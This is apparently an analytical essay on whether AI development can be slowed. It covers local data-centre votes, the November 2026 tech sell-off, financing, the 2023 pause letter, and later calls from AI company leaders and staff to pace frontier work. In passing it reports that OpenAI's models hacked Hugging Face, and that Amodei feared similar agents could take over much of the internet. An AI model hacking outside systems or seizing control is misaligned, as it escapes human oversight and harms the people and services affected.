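The last figure comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, and the 2025 total comes from TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. The trend is clearly upwards, but the sums fluctuate. A single quarter accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 2025 total, presumably because a few enormous projects make up most of that quarter's sum.

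These figures are also a weaker measure of cancelled construction than a headline suggests. In the first summary, where the firm separated blocked projects from delayed ones, only 28 per cent of the money was in blocked projects. Delayed projects may still open. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) examined how the firm had counted, and reports that language models and human analysts compiled the list together and included projects held up by permits or changes in regulation. The list also includes several large projects that no local group had opposed, where the company had withdrawn one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby.

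Those projects moved only a few miles. When a county turns away a data centre, the fraction of lost work that moves elsewhere (*m*) may be close to 1, because the next county has the same power companies and laws. Many refusals may therefore reduce national capacity very little.

Another firm, Sightline Climate, counted more strictly and had nine cancelled projects in its database in February 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Nearly six gigawatts of new capacity had opened in 2025, and five more were under construction. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* reports that the firm also expected 30–50 per cent of the capacity due in 2026 to arrive late. The causes included power shortages, slow permits and local opposition, and nobody has separated their effects. Local opposition had probably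 delayed a good deal of construction by early 2026 but stopped little of it.

### From zoning to the ballot

Voters then began deciding the matter directly. On 3 November 2026, 41 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in ten states, the largest wave of such votes on record according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). By mid-November, voters had decided 47 measures that year, and 46 went against the data centres (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

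A result of 46 to 1 doesn't show how the whole country would vote. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) found in September that citizens' petitions had put 31 of that year's 38 measures on the ballot. People organise petitions where they are already angry, and places that welcome a data centre seldom hold a vote on it. Nine of the 38 measures were only advisory.

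The binding measures vary a great deal. Hollis, Maine, scheduled a December vote on a 180-day moratorium covering data centres of at least 2,500 square feet, about the size of a large house. In Mandan, North Dakota, a proposed ban would apply to data centres of 25 megawatts or more, about a fortieth of the New Carlisle site. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, were to decide whether their city could issue up to $55 billion in bonds for one developer's project. McCauley notes that this was not a direct vote on whether to build the project, but rejecting the bonds could make it harder to finance.

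Opponents' reasons are mostly local too. They worry about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and lost green space. Few of them are trying to slow down AI, and they can oppose a data centre without having a view on whether AI is inevitable. Developers can address these concerns more easily than a fear of superintelligence, for example by paying for their own power lines or building where water is less scarce, though some have sued instead.

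State legislatures have gone less far. They received more than 300 data centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and members in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria. Data Center Watch writes that Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a national moratorium in December 2025, arguing that it would give democracy time to catch up with the technology. Congress has not passed one. Developers couldn't get round a national moratorium by moving to the next county, as they can when one county refuses them. They would have to build abroad or wait, and Washington could make building abroad harder, since it already controls exports of the chips. A national moratorium would therefore have a much lower *m* than the local ones, at least at first, and we can infer little about its effects from the local record.

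### What the industry expected

Data Center Frontier, a trade publication, recalled in 2026 that the build-out had usually been described as "inevitable" throughout 2024 and 2025. The industry's statements after the November votes were more cautious. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, told a conference on 4 November that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler was asking, "Do we need to build outside the United States?" She called this a way of hedging enormous investments (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*).

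Her remark is a mild warning about relocation. It is more believable than OpenAI's 2024 prediction that engineers would leave California over a safety law, because a moratorium would stop a company from building on its chosen site. But the warning also serves Meta's interests. As of November, the five sites under construction with the largest planned capacity were all in the United States, so any move abroad would first appear in later projects.

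UBS estimated that around 30 per cent of the US data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028 was at risk from possible construction pauses, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology companies, expected at least 10 per cent of the 800–1,000 planned AI data centres never to be built. He still expected the industry's capital spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2027, with slower growth afterwards.

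A rough calculation shows what UBS's figure would mean if the whole 30 per cent were lost and none of it moved. If new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of chip sales has since 2024, losing 30 per cent of a year's additions sets the build-out back by

ln(1 / 0.7) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.39 years,

or a little under five months. If growth had slowed to 30 per cent a year by then, the same loss would amount to about 16 months. The fast-growth answer looks like a modest delay, and the slow-growth answer would use up more than the whole American lead over China, by most of the estimates in the race section. Neither is the end of AI. Which one is closer depends on how fast the industry would have grown anyway, and that depends largely on money.

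### The fall of 5 November

Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, two days after the election. The Nasdaq closed down 5.5 per cent, the S&P 500 4.4 per cent and the Dow 3.4 per cent. The fall could be read as a sign that investors think rules can kill AI. Investors deserve more trust than lobbyists in one respect, because they lose money if they are wrong.

Reuters reported that investors feared the Democrats' victory would stall construction, that higher interest rates had already made it difficult for smaller firms to borrow, and that people doubted the enormous spending on AI would pay off. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, also cites heavy selling in Asia overnight, a rebound in the oil price and weak results from technology companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) notes that market coverage did not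 establish that the election was the only cause.

The timing also fits the political explanation poorly. Investors knew the main results by the morning of 4 November, and that day the Dow rose 3 per cent and the S&P 500 1.6 per cent. Prices normally adjust to news of this size within minutes. Some investors may have needed a day to think about data centres, and Powell McCormick's comments came in between, but it is at least as likely that much of Thursday's fall had other causes.

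Shares had also been falling for weeks, and it had not taken any action by voters or regulators to bring them down. The Nasdaq lost 2.6 per cent on 22 October, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). A week later Alphabet, Google's parent, fell 13 per cent in a day after disappointing results, and Intel then fell 29 per cent.

Wednesday's prices are better evidence than Thursday's. The market as a whole rose, but Vistra, which generates electricity, fell 14 per cent, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, fell 13 per cent. Nvidia fell 3 per cent. Some of the biggest technology companies, which pay for the data centres, rose. This is roughly what one would expect if investors had just learned that fewer data centres would be built, because suppliers would lose sales, while companies that already own large sites would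 face less new competition and might spend less. It suggests that investors took moratoria seriously, but not that they expected moratoria to ruin the leading AI companies.

### What a proper test would need

Economists have a standard method for this kind of question, called an *event study*. It compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return one would have expected without the news:

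abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual drift and β measures how strongly it normally moves with the market, both estimated from earlier months. Suppose Nvidia has an α of about zero and a β of 2, so it usually moves twice as much as the market. On a day when the market falls 4.4 per cent, the formula predicts that Nvidia will fall 8.8 per cent. Nvidia was down about 9 per cent during the day on 5 November, so news about Nvidia in particular would explain almost none of the fall.

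That can't be quite right either, because Nvidia is a large part of the market, and bad news about AI pulls down the benchmark along with the share. A study of 5 November would need a benchmark made up of companies that have little to do with AI. (Four of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose that day, so such companies existed.)

An estimate based on share prices would also need to account for how surprised investors were. If a Democratic victory would lower the value of a data centre company by 10 per cent, and investors already thought it 70 per cent likely, the price would have dropped by 7 per cent before election day and would fall only about another 3 per cent on the result. A one-day change can therefore understate the effect of rules, though other bad news can also exaggerate it.

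The best comparison would be between companies that differ mainly in where they planned to build. If the share prices of firms with sites in places that passed moratoria fell further than those of similar firms with sites elsewhere, and fell when the local results arrived, the votes would be the obvious cause. Forty-one measures in ten states provide more cases than a single national election, but many of the developers are private and have no share price, and many of the results arrived on the same night.

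Another comparison, between two falls in the Nasdaq, offers only limited evidence. On 14 September the index lost 147 points after the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). By midday on 5 November it had lost more than nine times as many points. Either investors doubted that anyone would act on the executives' request, or the November fall had bigger causes than a fear of slower AI development.

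Even a perfect event study would measure expected profits, not the pace of AI progress. For example, chip companies could lose a third of their value because customers had found a way to do the same work with fewer chips, and AI would then be advancing faster.

### Debt without a regulator

The build-out could also shrink without any new rules. Hyperscalers long paid for their data centres with cash from their other businesses, but in June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that their combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or run down their savings. The smaller specialists known as *neoclouds*, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, already depended on heavy borrowing. Shares in both had fallen by half or more between the Nasdaq's record on 6 October and the day of the sell-off, so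 most of their trouble probably came before the vote. The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default reached a record on 5 November.

In *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, written days before the election, Lang and Uberti (2026) attribute the October losses to slower growth, dwindling cash and AI products that took business from the same companies' older products. Amazon had just reported plunging free cash flow. One fund manager told Reuters that AI would certainly transform the world in the long run, but that not every AI share was sensibly priced. Both could be true, since railways kept spreading after many of the investors who paid for them had lost their money.

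A year earlier, people had already argued about who would bear such losses. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a conference that the government might provide a "backstop" for the borrowing behind AI infrastructure. With a government guarantee, lenders would charge less interest, and taxpayers would pay if the borrower failed. OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, many times its annual revenue, so critics took her remark as a request for a bailout in advance.

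Friar withdrew the word within hours. Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. The previous month, however, the company had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. The two positions are compatible, because a tax credit lowers the cost of building without making the public liable for the debt, but tax credits and guarantees both involve public money.

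David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies, and that if one failed, others would take its place. This is the inevitability claim applied to a single firm, with a high *m* between competitors. It is in some tension with the administration's warning a month later that state rules would destroy AI in its infancy. If the industry could carry on without OpenAI, it should also be able to handle modest compliance requirements. Sacks could answer that a bankruptcy removes one company while a law burdens all of them, which is a fair point about a severe law but not a good defence of the warning when applied to a law like SB 53.

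It is uncertain how close the money is to running out. In August 2026 Epoch AI used Anthropic's build-out to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. That was before the autumn's losses. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) reported that AI shares were still falling on 19 November because investors feared the boom might be over. Anthropic is also one of the strongest borrowers in the industry, so its case is weak evidence about financing for the neoclouds.

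Debt and regulation interact, which is why people confuse their effects. Suppose a neocloud has borrowed $10 billion at 9 per cent for a site, and a six-month moratorium stops construction halfway through. The company owes $450 million in interest for those six months while the site earns nothing and the chips it has ordered get older. The same moratorium would do Google little harm. If the neocloud fails, its managers will blame the moratorium and its critics will blame the loan. Both will be partly right, since the company could have survived either one alone. A hyperscaler may then buy the half-built site cheaply. Moratoria that hit indebted firms hardest could therefore leave even fewer companies in control of AI compute, which would make that compute easier for a government to control later.

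## Calls from researchers and AI companies to slow down, 2023–2026

Most people who voted against data centres had local complaints, but some people who build AI have asked for a slowdown because of the technology itself. Their first well-known appeal was an open letter in March 2023.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the main developers, and that governments should impose one if the developers didn't act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules that outside experts could check. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including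 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

Critics replied that a pause was impossible or that it would help China. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that only governments could realistically stop every team from scaling up its models, and that it would be awful innovation policy for them to do so. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, opposed a pause because "it will simply benefit China". In Hirschman's terms these are a futility argument and a jeopardy argument, and both can be true only if some developers would pause while others carried on. Ng also conceded a lot by making an exception for governments, since the letter had asked them to step in.

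No developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, but Google was already training its Gemini models, and Musk launched xAI in July. Senator Blumenthal correctly predicted that a pause wouldn't happen. But nobody with the power to impose one tried, so the outcome is weak evidence about whether an attempt would have failed.

### "Someone will build it"

Developers who think AI is dangerous have usually justified building it by claiming that it is inevitable. In a May 2015 email that came out years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with several others that December. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021, makes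 a similar argument. Lawfare quotes its premise, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", and the company concludes from this that careful developers should be at the frontier.

The argument works if a rival would do the same work by the same date. In that case, a company that stays out delays nothing, and by taking part it might make the result safer. In the first section's model, this condition means *m* is close to 1 between companies.

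However, a new company adds to the total work done, as well as taking over some that others would have done, because it raises extra money, buys extra chips and gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Suppose a capability needs 100 units of work and the world does 10 a year. If a new company raises the pace to 12, its founders are right that the capability was coming anyway, but it arrives after 8.3 years instead of 10, which is 20 months sooner.

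In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence induces others to race too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because technologies develop where the money is, and regulation changes where it goes.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) accepts part of the criticism, admitting that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He argues that rivals copy a leading company's safety practices, partly to compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. But he also says that a company that isn't in the lead can influence rivals this way to some extent, which weakens the case for leading. Nobody has measured whether the benefit of the copied safety practices outweighs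 the time lost to acceleration.

The critics haven't shown that AI would not have been built without these companies. Google owned DeepMind before OpenAI existed, and Google researchers invented the design behind today's language models. The new companies more likely affected when AI was built than whether it was, but the timing matters a great deal to anyone who thinks safety research needs more time.

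### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A copy of the page that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison reports 1,324 by 2 August.

Signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made up about 4 per cent of the three companies' staff, according to figures in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The share was 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. But the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

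It asks for less than the 2023 letter did. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They say that AI may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that the world has no way to slow all frontier AI development if it needs to.

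They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. In a version with two equal companies, each can race or slow down. The table gives one company's payoff, where higher is better.

| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
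|---|---|---|
| Company races | 1 | 4 |
| Company slows down | 0 | 3 |

Each company gets one point more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 point, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A promise to slow down won't prevent this, because each company gains by breaking it, so they need a penalty of more than one point for racing.

Now suppose that the winner of a race might lose control of what it built, so racing against a slower rival is worth only 2. A company would then prefer to slow down if it were confident that its rival would too. Reliable inspection might be enough to get both to slow down, without any penalty. If the signatories really fear losing control of AI, their situation may be closer to this game than to a prisoner's dilemma. Investors who care mainly about market share would make it more like a prisoner's dilemma again.

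Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals who agree to hold back better products look like a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that people at the labs worry about antitrust investigations if they cooperate on safety. A government might therefore have to permit a joint slowdown as well as enforce it.

The claim that no company can slow down alone is a little too strong. Axios reports that, by Altman's account, the Hugging Face hack forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic later delayed a model without an incident forcing it to. It seems safer to say that no company expects it can slow down alone for long.

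### Amodei's proposals

Amodei went further than the employees' letter on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The Hugging Face hack also worried him. He thought a similar group of AI agents, if more capable and no better behaved, might be able to take over much of the internet within 6–12 months.

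He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as banks do with some supervisors. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

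Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development the same day, according to Murphy (2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His point is fair for technical research but doesn't apply to institutions. According to the July letter, the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown. People could have started building those tools in 2023 without a better model than GPT-4.

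On 30 November he outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block the training of models as well as their release. Its newest element is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.

The wait would cost less time than its length suggests, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Let *w* be the wait in days, and suppose the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one did. During the wait, researchers do work that the new model would have helped them finish in *w*/*r* days, so the time lost is

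*w* × (1 − 1/*r*).

| Wait | Days lost if *r* = 1.25 | Days lost if *r* = 2 | Days lost if *r* = 10 | Most rounds of self-improvement a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 | 7 | 13 | 26 |
| 60 days | 12 | 30 | 54 | 6 |
| 90 days | 18 | 45 | 81 | 4 |

The rule would therefore slow development only a little while AI gives researchers modest help, and much more if progress began to accelerate rapidly. The last column shows the limit on the pace of development. Even if a new model could design its successor in an afternoon, a developer with a 90-day wait could repeat the process only four times a year. A developer might try to evade the rule by making improvements too small to count as significant, so a regulator would have to define the threshold carefully.

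Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 flaws in its own systems.

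He still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". This is hard to reconcile with a law that lets a government block a company's training runs, since the government could pause American development by blocking every company's runs at once. He presumably means that nobody could pause AI worldwide, but that is a claim about China and other countries, and it would be clearer to say so.

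### Regulatory capture

David Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve itself, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026) reports that in September Sacks had treated the alarm as a political ploy and suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Coxon had accused the frontier laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

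Anthropic stood to gain from a slowdown. Karpf points out that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, the company was ahead of its competitors and about to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown would tend to keep companies in their current positions, and Amodei himself says coordination would spare developers from "sacrificing commercial advantage". The weaker bill that Anthropic had circulated in October also gives people reason to doubt its motives.

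The waiting period fits the charge less well. It would apply when a model significantly advances the frontier, so it would most delay whichever company was ahead and give rivals time to catch up. Start-ups far from the frontier would face none of these rules. Audits and evaluators might deter a new company from trying to reach the frontier, but such a company would already need billions of dollars for chips.

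Sacks's charge also depends on regulation being effective, because a law can't protect Anthropic from competitors unless it can stop or delay some of them. Anyone who makes the charge therefore accepts that regulation can affect who builds AI, and perhaps how soon. Even if Anthropic does want fewer competitors, it could still be right that AI is dangerous.

The administration's behaviour changed during the autumn. Parekh writes that Washington called the September warnings a hoax. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

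### China and the problem of checking

The China objection is stronger against a repeated waiting period than against a one-off delay. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set American developers back 45 days per generation. Five generations would use up a seven-month American lead, assuming Chinese developers did not also slow down or rely on copying American models.

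Amodei shares the worry that an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Much as in his 2023 Senate testimony, he proposes tightening export controls while American companies slow down. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. This approach could work for some time, but a country has little reason to join a slowdown if it expects its rival to use it to stay ahead. The third step of Amodei's plan needs China's cooperation, and the export controls make that harder to get.

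A treaty would also need verification. Inspectors can find a data centre, but a waiting period forbids one use of a model inside a company, and a breach would leave no trace outside the company. Anthropic's version still allows safety and security research with the new model, so evaluators would have to judge what employees were using it for. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could do that in San Francisco. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company admitting American evaluators on those terms, or an American company admitting Chinese ones.

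The Institute for Progress recommends starting smaller, by using existing talks with China to agree on guidelines and prepare ways to check that they are followed. Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could make American companies pace their work today "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". If so, the tools still missing are mostly international.

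### "You need to stop the car!"

Other critics think these proposals would hardly slow anything. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the July letter "softpedaling", in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces. He objects to its opening statement that a good future with AI "is not guaranteed". Experts, he says, disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20 per cent or more than 90 per cent, and officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about it that way.

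The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After the November essay, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, a critical level of capability might be only six generations of models away. Under the rule Anthropic adopted, six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. His objection has much less force against the law Amodei proposed, under which six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12–18 months.

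In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups including ARI, Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote that companies decide how far their voluntary commitments go (ARI, 2026). The groups wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

### What Congress has proposed

By early December members of Congress had put forward three main bills on frontier AI and a ban on superintelligence. None had become law.

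| Proposal | What the government could slow or stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models | Introduced in July 2026, later revised |
| MONITOR Act | Any advanced model without approval for release | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models, and the rate at which capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and systems that could lead to it | Introduced in September 2026 |

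Hashim and colleagues explain that the first three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block models. All three rest on the assumptions that American law can reach the companies at the frontier, which is true at present, and that blocking a model in the United States does some good even if foreign developers carry on. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the employees' request because it is based on the idea that a government can set the pace of development.

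The superintelligence ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar rests on a much bigger assumption, that other countries will adopt one too. It would stop lawful work on superintelligence in the United States, but other countries could still build it. The idea also has support outside Congress. The Future of Life Institute lists more than 134,000 signatures on its 2025 statement calling for a prohibition until the public wants superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

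Congress has been slow to act on AI. Eleven AI bills had passed committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, while Amodei's September warning was about the next 6–12 months.

### What the companies' request is worth as evidence

On a single day at the start of December, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked again for strict limits, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). They know better than almost anyone what would slow their companies down, so their request is good evidence that some people who understand AI think governments can affect its pace.

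The argument that someone else will build advanced AI anyway is weaker if Google's AI chief, Altman, Amodei and Musk would all slow down under a common rule. In 2015, "someone else" meant Google. Under such a rule, the developers who carried on would mainly be Chinese companies and any American ones that refused to join. They might not advance the frontier as quickly, since the Chinese companies have so far only followed it.

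However, the limits companies place on themselves are better evidence than their calls to slow down. Musk signed the 2023 letter four months before he launched xAI. Anthropic recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but adopted 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the race with rivals. The gap roughly indicates how much more a company might accept from a law than it will do alone.

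Investors did not clearly object even to the shorter wait and the training delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence and six weeks is a short delay. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its safety and security work wasn't good enough by January. Extending it will cost the company much more if a rival releases a better model in the meantime.
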